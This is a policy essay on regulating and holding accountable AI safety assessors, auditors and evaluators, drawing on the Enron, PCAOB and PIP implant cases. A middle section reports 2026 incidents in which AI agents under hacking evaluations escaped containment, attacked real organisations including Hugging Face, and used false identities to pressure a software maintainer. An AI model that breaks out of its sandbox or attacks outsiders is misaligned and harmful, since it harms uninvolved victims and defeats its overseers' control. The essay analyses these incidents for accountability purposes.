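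Investigators need records to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for AB 1405's rule that registered auditors keep their documents for ten years. They also need a standard, because a court usually decides whether a professional was negligent by asking what a competent colleague would have done. But AI auditors often work in their own way. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that only 7% of those they surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. Without a shared standard, it would be hard for an injured person to prove that an auditor was negligent, or for a careful auditor to disprove it.

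Langenbucher adds that AI assessors often have to make predictions, and that the benchmarks for judging those predictions may emerge only afterwards. A jury that knows the patients died may struggle to see how reasonable the test looked beforehand.

### Enron's auditor

In November 2001 the American energy company Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by almost $600 million. It went bankrupt the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts throughout. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services to the company, so challenging the accounts could have cost Andersen far more than its audit fee.

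Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all of its roughly 85,000 staff, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

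Andersen's collapse showed that a false pass can destroy an auditor. It also left only four large accounting firms, which made governments reluctant to destroy another. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Even fewer assessors can examine a frontier AI model, so a regulator might hesitate to ban an assessor after a serious mistake.

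Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bars accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over to another partner after five years. It also moved supervision of auditors from the profession to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

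### What the inspectors have found

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff pick completed audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) cautions that an auditor can fail this check even if the client's accounts weren't materially wrong.

Two decades after Enron, audit deficiencies were still common. In 2024 inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). These rates are not representative of all audits, because inspectors mostly pick the ones they consider risky.

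The largest firms have since improved a great deal on paper. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that lacked enough evidence:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
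| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The four largest audit firms' combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% to 8% in a year, when earlier trends pointed to between 14% and 17%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient after the SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and ordered a substantial reduction in staff.

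The dates of the reports add to the suspicion, because the board dated all four the same day in 2025 but up to nine weeks apart in 2026. The gap could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings, though the author admits this is speculation, since the law keeps such challenges secret. Auditing probably did improve somewhat, because rates at all six firms were already falling before the PCAOB's leadership changed. The inspectors may also have picked different kinds of audit in 2025.

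Enforcement weakened as well. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

An AI regulator could copy the PCAOB's most useful practice and check finished audits without waiting for a disaster. SB 813 does not require California's agency to do this, and AB 1405 relies largely on complaints. But the inspectors would need something to check audits against, and AI has no equivalent of accounting standards. They would also need some protection from politicians, because when they report fewer bad audits, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the auditors have improved or the inspectors have become more lenient.

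### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. EU law required a certificate from a notified body before PIP could sell them, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. For years PIP secretly filled implants with an industrial gel that did not meet medical standards. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 later had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Tens of thousands of women abroad also had them.

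TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never had an implant examined. The German courts understood that TÜV had not inspected PIP's business records either, but French judges later found that auditors had seen PIP's orders for raw materials. TÜV argued that its job was to check the manufacturing process, not the implants, and that nobody could have detected the fraud. PIP had become insolvent, so many women sued TÜV.

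One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But it must stay alert, and if it sees evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate should stand.

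Langenbucher explains that the EU court let each country decide whether patients could claim damages, and that German and French judges reached opposite conclusions. The German court found that TÜV had done its duty and could rely on the documents PIP gave it. In a later case, it accepted that patients might be able to sue a notified body, depending on the facts.

French courts ruled both for and against TÜV over a decade of litigation. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, annulled that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

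DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, and about 2,700 women became entitled to compensation. The court rejected claims from women who had received their implants before September 2006. In a separate case that year, judges accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of 6,205 others whose papers did not show that they had the implant model TÜV certified, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

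The Cour de cassation (2023) then explained what TÜV should have noticed. The auditors had seen purchase records showing that PIP was buying too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. They had also found large, repeated faults in sterilisation and complaint handling. These signs justified a surprise visit. Instead, auditors from TÜV's French sister company played down the faults, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. The court also held that women with the implants could claim damages for anxiety.

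Le Quotidien du Médecin reported this as final confirmation that TÜV was liable. TÜV Rheinland stressed in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the Cour de cassation had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case to another appeal court, in Lyon. The Cour de cassation faulted the Paris judges for contradicting themselves about dates, since the missing gel should have alerted TÜV well before September 2006.

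French criminal courts had meanwhile convicted PIP's managers of fraud and treated TÜV as one of their victims. This is consistent with the civil rulings, because a company can be defrauded and still have been careless in failing to notice.

The duty to follow up warning signs suits AI well because it doesn't penalise auditors for honest mistakes or for failing to test everything. In the hospital case, the warning sign might be a computing bill showing that the developer kept training the model for weeks after the assessor tested it. An auditor who saw that bill would have to ask whether the test results still held.

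EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers. An AI assessor could do something similar quite cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of its tests on the public model, without telling the developer when.

### Should a clean audit protect the developer?

The families may sue the developer as well as the assessor, so a legislature has to decide how much a clean audit should help the developer in court. California's lawmakers considered letting a clean audit create a presumption of reasonable care, but eventually made it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

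People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption's strength depends on how much proof it takes to overcome it. The families would have to show specifically what the developer did wrong, although the developer and its auditor hold most of the evidence. If the audit counts only as evidence, the judge or jury can weigh it with the rest.

The choice affects which auditor a developer wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the families claim $100 million and would have a 60% chance of winning without an audit. The developer would then pay $60 million on average. Also suppose that a strict auditor would have passed the developer's flawed model 30% of the time, and a lenient auditor 90%.

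With a presumption, a clean report cuts the families' chance to 20%, saving the developer $40 million on average. As ordinary evidence, a clean report cuts it to 45% and saves $15 million. But if the families can show that the lenient auditor barely looked, its report cuts their chance only to 57% and saves $3 million. Multiplying each saving by the chance of getting a clean report gives the value of each auditor to the developer:

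| Legal effect of a clean report | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor | Gain from choosing the lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of reasonable care | $12m | $36m | $24m |
| Evidence, but the court cannot tell good audits from bad | $4.5m | $13.5m | $9m |
| Evidence, and the court can tell | $4.5m | $2.7m | –$1.8m |

The presumption gives the developer the most reason to shop for a lenient auditor. Treating the audit as evidence reduces that incentive, but removes it only if courts can recognise a bad audit. They would need the full report, the auditor's working papers and an expert to explain them.

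A presumption does have the advantage of making even a strict audit worth $12 million to the developer instead of $4.5 million, so more developers would volunteer for one. This matters in California, where audits are optional, but not in Illinois, which requires them for large developers.

Supporters of a presumption might answer that the state can keep lenient auditors out of the market. Scholl doubts this would be enough. He argues that if certification shields developers, and assessors compete for their business, the assessors will do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. He points out that credit rating agencies also had government approval before 2008.

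Treating audits as evidence could discourage developers from commissioning them, since a bad report could help families suing the developer. Several people interviewed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues said that company lawyers discourage audits so that the company can deny knowing about problems. A rule that rewards developers only for good audits would not fix this. It would be better to require audits and let courts hold a developer's failure to look for problems against it.

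A developer that relies on a clean audit in court should also have to disclose every other assessment of the same model, so that the jury does not see only the most favorable one.

### Should the families be able to sue the assessor?

Making assessors liable for damages would give them a reason to care about people who are not their clients. It would also give victims someone to sue if the developer went bankrupt, as the French breast implant maker PIP did. The largest AI companies could pay far more than PIP could, but a start-up might not be able to, and a catastrophe could bankrupt even a large company.

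The European Union's new rules on defective products do not fill this gap for victims. They treat software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, but do not cover the people who certify it. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher finds it unclear whether the insurance must cover harm to the public or only claims by the company that hired them.

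The main objection to liability is that small non-profits would leave the field. The state laws define an incident as catastrophic at $1 billion in property damage, which is about 14 times what donors promised METR in 2026. No careful charity would risk its existence on a test it runs for free. Langenbucher expects insurance to be expensive because the standards are too vague to predict who would win a lawsuit.

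After the French ruling of 2018, the law firm Jones Day (2019) similarly warned that greater liability would further strain Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, which were already too few. If the same happened in AI, developers might have to turn to large accounting firms, which can afford to defend lawsuits but also sell consulting to the companies they would check.

Langenbucher also argues against holding assessors strictly liable, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful. An assessor often sees only part of a system, so it is rarely the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The public may still take a certificate about one narrow question as approval of the whole product. An assessor should not have to pay for harm from anything it never claimed to have checked, provided its report made those limits clear.

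These are good arguments against unlimited or strict liability, but they do not justify protecting careless assessors from every claim. TÜV's auditors ignored warning signs, but the French courts faulted them for a lack of care, not for joining in the fraud. The federal discussion draft would make licensed IVOs liable only for wilful misconduct. Under a rule like that, PIP's victims would probably have received nothing from TÜV.

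A legislature could instead make assessors fully liable for dishonesty, liable up to a limit for negligence, and not liable for honest error. The limit would let an insurer calculate the most it could lose. Tying the limit to the assessor's fee would suit an accounting firm but not METR, which charges no fee, so a fixed sum might work better.

It also makes sense to treat a signed pass differently from a research finding. An auditor who signs a pass declares that a developer's safeguards meet a standard, and invites others to rely on that conclusion. An evaluator who reports that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and explains what the test could not measure, has not told anyone that the model is safe. If a legislature imposed liability for negligence only for signed passes, most non-profit evaluators could carry on as before.

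### What auditors want the law to do

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an AI audit, for their views on regulation. Of the 152, 95% wanted the law to require audits, but they disagreed about whether it should cover every AI system or only those with high stakes. Most (82%) wanted compulsory disclosure of at least some of the results.

They were much less interested in rules for auditors. When they ranked 13 possible measures, a law requiring audits came first, followed by telling people when an automated system makes decisions about them, and then a system for reporting harm. The three lowest were formal accreditation of auditors, a single central regulator, and certificates for AI systems that pass an audit.

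Auditors stand to gain from a law that creates work for them and have little reason to support one that lets the state reject them. The respondents were also mostly American and answered before ChatGPT appeared. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about how to regulate assessors of frontier models. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend a formal system for evaluating auditors, and perhaps accrediting them, despite the respondents' lack of enthusiasm.

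The auditors' accounts of their own work are more useful. Four in five had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65% said clients had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. An auditor could therefore take the blame for harm it had warned about. If auditors had to record each recommendation and developers had to record their responses, a court could see whether the hospital's patients died because the assessor missed the danger or because the developer ignored the assessor's warning.

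## Accountability for harm done during testing

Testing an AI model can harm companies that do not know the test is taking place. This harm occurs while the test is running, whereas a false pass does harm after the model's release. In 2026, AI models got into real computer systems during several evaluations of their hacking ability, and the companies and officials involved had to explain how tests meant to make AI safer had harmed outsiders.

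### How a test can reach outsiders

Evaluators often measure a model's hacking ability with a "capture-the-flag" exercise. They hide a piece of secret information, the flag, in a simulated company network and tell the model to break in and find it. They usually switch off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using the model to hack, to see the most it can do. The exercise is safe only while the model cannot leave the simulated network. If someone leaves a connection to the internet open, the model may look for the flag on a real company's computers.

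Very hard tasks make this more likely. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During the incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A human tester who could find no solution would probably have reported the task as broken, but the agents kept looking for answers elsewhere.

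Dangerous runs can also be rare enough to miss. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of those records would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six.

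### The environments that Irregular built

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, builds simulated networks and helps AI companies test their models in them. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The OpenAI incident is separate from the Hugging Face breach, which happened in a test OpenAI ran itself.

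Anthropic has given the fullest account. It supplied the models and told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected. In the most serious case, a model mistook a real company for its fictional target and reached a database of several hundred customer or business records. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

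Meta and Anthropic described the cause differently. Meta said a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its Muse Spark model internet access, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It said neither company knew about the open connection, and that either could have found it by checking the environment beforehand or reading the records more thoroughly.

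In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally made internet access available. It had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real web address, and models from several of its customers attacked the real site. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario". But Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios, so the unlucky name explains only one of them.

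The victims learned of the intrusions late. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and found three incidents by the next day. It wrote to the three organisations on July 27, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. Without OpenAI's disclosure in July, these companies might still not know about the intrusions.

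Anthropic also changed its view of how much its models were to blame. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. When its researchers replayed part of one run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

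Both the open connection and the model's behaviour therefore contributed to the harm. Irregular or Anthropic could have closed the connection, and Anthropic believes this would have prevented all four incidents. But only Anthropic could have trained the model to stop when it reached a real company's systems.

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them on stricter terms. It also gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Irregular disabled the evaluation with the problematic name and received unwelcome press attention. Both companies said they were working to address the effects on the victims, but neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's account mentions compensation.

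### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI supplied the models, built the environment and ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, so it had no contractor to share the blame. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, as OpenAI (2026) explained in a July statement.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation, fixed some weaknesses and let the hacking tests resume. OpenAI says the managers in charge of that response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within a week.

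OpenAI's monitoring was also slower than that of its victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder, and told the public on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI led to a wider investigation on July 19. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

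Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed in the breach was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. The agents also used accounts on other companies' services, and OpenAI said it was notifying the owners.

Outside investigators have not fully examined the missed warnings. METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, and METR relied on free OpenAI credits for its inquiry, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The period they studied begins after OpenAI had let the tests resume, so public knowledge of the decisions in May and early July comes mainly from the company itself.

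In an August letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office as *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of states complained that OpenAI had never confirmed whether its supposedly isolated environment really was isolated. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24.

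### The AI Security Institute's test

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

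In the worst incident, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its findings on August 4. The two organisations then removed what the agent had left behind and notified the GitHub users it had interacted with.

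AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran, and it had not told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of bounds.

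AISI responded faster than OpenAI, but its decision to leave internet access on was more deliberate than Irregular's mistake. A government tester can be as careless as a private one, even without a client to please.

| | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Hugging Face breach | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who set up the environment | Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
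| How the model reached the internet | A connection left open by mistake | Through an unknown flaw in a closed environment | A connection left open on purpose |
| Who could have stopped it | Anthropic or Irregular | OpenAI | AISI; the developers could have refused to let it switch off the filters |
| Who told the victims | Anthropic, up to three months later for the incidents it disclosed in July | Nobody; Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | AISI, within about a week in GitHub's case |
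| Main consequences | A pause in testing and bad publicity | Subpoenas and a lawsuit | AISI's changes to its own procedures |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company on November 16, 2026. He brought two claims under general state law, not SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its tests and by letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

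California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped.

OpenAI's account of the events in May and July supports part of this claim. The company can answer that nobody could have predicted the particular software flaw its agents used. But Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI should have known about that flaw if he can show it should have expected some way out to exist and watched for it.

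Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that these were not 80 successful attacks. Bonta cites another escape on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company allegedly detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before anyone intervened.

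OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and improved its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had cooperated with Bonta's office, but Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

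Pusateri is right that other developers' models have also attacked outsiders, but that does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. Bonta also has reasons to start with OpenAI, because its case involved hundreds of agents working together and its staff had seen warnings weeks earlier. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation.

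The other remedies could matter more. Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. The suit seeks to make the company adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court agrees, it will set a safety standard for AI testing that California's legislature has not written, though the standard would bind only OpenAI.

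### The case for rules on evaluators

A legislature could write such a standard for everyone. The main precautions are already fairly clear, because the organisations involved have had to adopt them. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company lists what it now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
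- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, so that staff can fix any weakness.
- Make sure that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be untrue.
- Watch each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The first precaution would have prevented Anthropic's incidents with Irregular. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. Live monitoring might have caught them, and checking for unsolvable tasks might have given them less reason to leave.

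A public standard would have an advantage over Anthropic's private one, because a developer that sets the security conditions for its own evaluators could use them to exclude an evaluator it disliked, or relax them when it wanted a test finished quickly. The standard should also cover tests by a developer's own staff. If it applied only to outside evaluators, it would not cover the Hugging Face breach.

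Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. A sensible rule would allow internet access when the tester could justify it and reliably stop a run that went wrong. AISI now requires its own staff to justify internet access instead of treating it as normal.

Evaluators also need time to take these precautions. Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of tests that can involve thousands of simulations. A law that required evaluators to check every environment but let developers keep such deadlines would encourage evaluators to rush the checks.

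There is also a gap in reporting, because SB 53 places the duty to report incidents on developers and defines incidents too narrowly to cover most of these intrusions. Governor Newsom's expert panel has recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters. But the panel was concerned with reports to government, and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked also needed to know about the attacks. A tester should have to tell the victim directly, since the victim may need to change passwords and warn customers.

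A short reporting deadline alone would have made little difference to Anthropic's victims, because Anthropic told them three days after it found the incidents but about three months after the earliest attack. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require testers to search the records of every risky test soon after it ends. Otherwise a tester could avoid reporting an intrusion by never looking for one.

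Compulsory insurance would help victims recover their losses from a small evaluator. Suppose a test causes $10 million of damage and the contractor responsible has only $2 million. Without insurance, victims who can claim only from the contractor would bear most of the loss. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the test environment before covering it. The environment should be easier to assess than the quality of an audit, because an engineer can check whether a network is closed.

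Existing rules do little of this. California will be able to suspend an IVO for cybersecurity lapses, but a firm that only builds test environments does not need to become an IVO. A new rule should apply to whoever operates the test environment.

### The case for holding the developer responsible

Someone whose records a model has deleted cannot easily find out whether the developer or its contractor left a connection open. Even Anthropic and Irregular attributed the open connection in their case to a misunderstanding. If developers were always liable for harm done in tests they commissioned, the victim could claim from the developer, which could then recover some of the money from the contractor. American courts already hold clients liable in a similar way for some unusually dangerous work, such as blasting, even when a contractor does it.

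The developer also has more opportunities than anyone else to prevent the harm. It chooses the contractor, decides whether to supply a model without its usual filters and can insist on seeing the records. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It meant this as a way of improving its procedures, not as an admission of legal liability, but the law could reasonably hold every developer to the same standard.

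A contractor might take less care if it knew that the developer would pay for its mistakes. The developer's right to recover money from the contractor would reduce this problem, but only if the contractor had assets or insurance. The isolation rules would still let a regulator act against a careless contractor before anyone suffered a loss.

Developer liability is harder to justify when someone else controls the test. AISI chose to leave internet access on and to omit a warning about real people. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to pay for the resulting harm, they would have good reason to demand control over AISI's settings or to stop supplying models without filters. AISI would then be less independent and might learn less about what the models can do. Similarly, a developer that was liable for every independent researcher's experiments would have a new excuse to close their accounts.

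It would be fairer to make developers liable to outsiders for tests they run or commission, and to make public bodies and independent evaluators liable for conditions they set themselves. A developer should still share liability in the second case if it knew about a danger and did not disclose it. For example, if its staff had seen a model attack real systems in an earlier test, they should have to warn the next evaluator before handing the model over.

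## Proposals that bind both sides, and their rivals

Most laws enacted so far regulate developers or assessors, not the relationship between them. Several proposals would connect the two by requiring developers to hire a government-licensed assessor. Rival proposals would have a government agency do the testing, or require developers to buy insurance so that whoever judges a model's safety loses money when the judgement is wrong.

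### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Instead of writing detailed safety rules, a government would regulate private companies that write and enforce them. The system would work in five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a model may give real help with a biological weapon.
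2. Private regulators apply for licences and show how their methods would achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its oversight.
4. The private regulator sets the detailed rules, checks the developer and can penalise it.
5. The government checks the results and takes the licence away from a regulator whose clients fall short.

The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the case for private regulators before criticising it. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. A private regulator could replace a test as soon as models learned to recognise it, while a legislature might need a year. Supporters also expect competition to help, because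 a regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety would attract clients.

All this depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can judge a traffic rule by counting road deaths each year, but AI catastrophes should be so rare that several years without one would reveal little about how well the private regulators were doing. The government would have to rely on test results instead, and deciding which tests to trust is much of the technical work that supporters want to take away from officials.

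### Fathom's opt-in version

Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, turned the idea into model legislation. The government would still set the outcomes and license the IVOs, but developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that earned a certificate would get partial protection from some lawsuits.

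Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could also impose serious penalties on a client. A Fathom IVO could only refuse or withdraw its certificate, and would risk losing the client's fees by doing so. An assessor with only that power will be tempted to overlook anything short of a disaster, whereas one that can fine a client can punish a small fault and keep working with the company.

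If joining is optional, the system's legal protection would appeal more to a rich developer, which has a lot to lose in court, than to a start-up with few assets. The start-up might stay out even if its model were just as dangerous.

Connecticut's pilot scheme comes closest to this plan. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs for it.

Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. That is a good reason not to dismiss its plan as the industry's own. Fathom's funding does not make the IVOs independent, though, because developers would choose and pay them.

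### Would assessors compete to be lenient?

Scholl's prediction that IVOs would compete on speed and cost rests partly on the delay between fees and penalties. Before 2008, credit rating agencies earned their fees immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

He also doubts that customers would demand strict assessors. People who buy a building usually want a strict fire code because their own building might burn down. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since much of the harm could fall on others.

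According to Scholl, proponents reply that an IVO can lose its licence if its clients fail to achieve the outcomes the government sets. Losing a licence would hurt more than the small fines accountants sometimes pay. But the threat works only if someone is likely to discover that the IVO was lenient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient IVO is caught only if one of its clients causes a disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The IVO would have about a 90% chance of keeping its licence for ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If leniency doubled its revenue, many owners would take that risk. If officials instead repeated a sample of its tests every year, with a 50% chance of exposing it each time, its chance of lasting three years would be one in eight. The proponents' reply is therefore convincing only if the government looks for bad assessments instead of waiting for an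 accident.

Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition meant to improve the science of testing. A government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to assessors whose results hold up when officials repeat the tests. Assessors would then compete on accuracy instead of trying to please developers. This system would need more qualified groups than the handful that exist now.

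Freedman makes a different argument, that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl answers that the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics. He is right that a licence cannot make a finding uncontroversial. But if the findings are public, a politician who ignores one must do so openly.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a detailed federal plan in July 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the state laws. It divides them into tiers, and companies in the higher tiers owe the duties of the lower ones too:

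- **Frontier developers** must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that they followed it. These companies have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
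- **Very large frontier developers** must also hire an IVO for continuing assessment. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

The auditor, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a company kept its promises. The IVO would judge whether those promises were good enough. It would also examine models the company used only internally, and the company would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff.

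The spending test partly closes the gap that lets well-funded start-ups avoid the heavier duties under state law. But the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be in charge, could only raise the thresholds, not lower them as training became cheaper.

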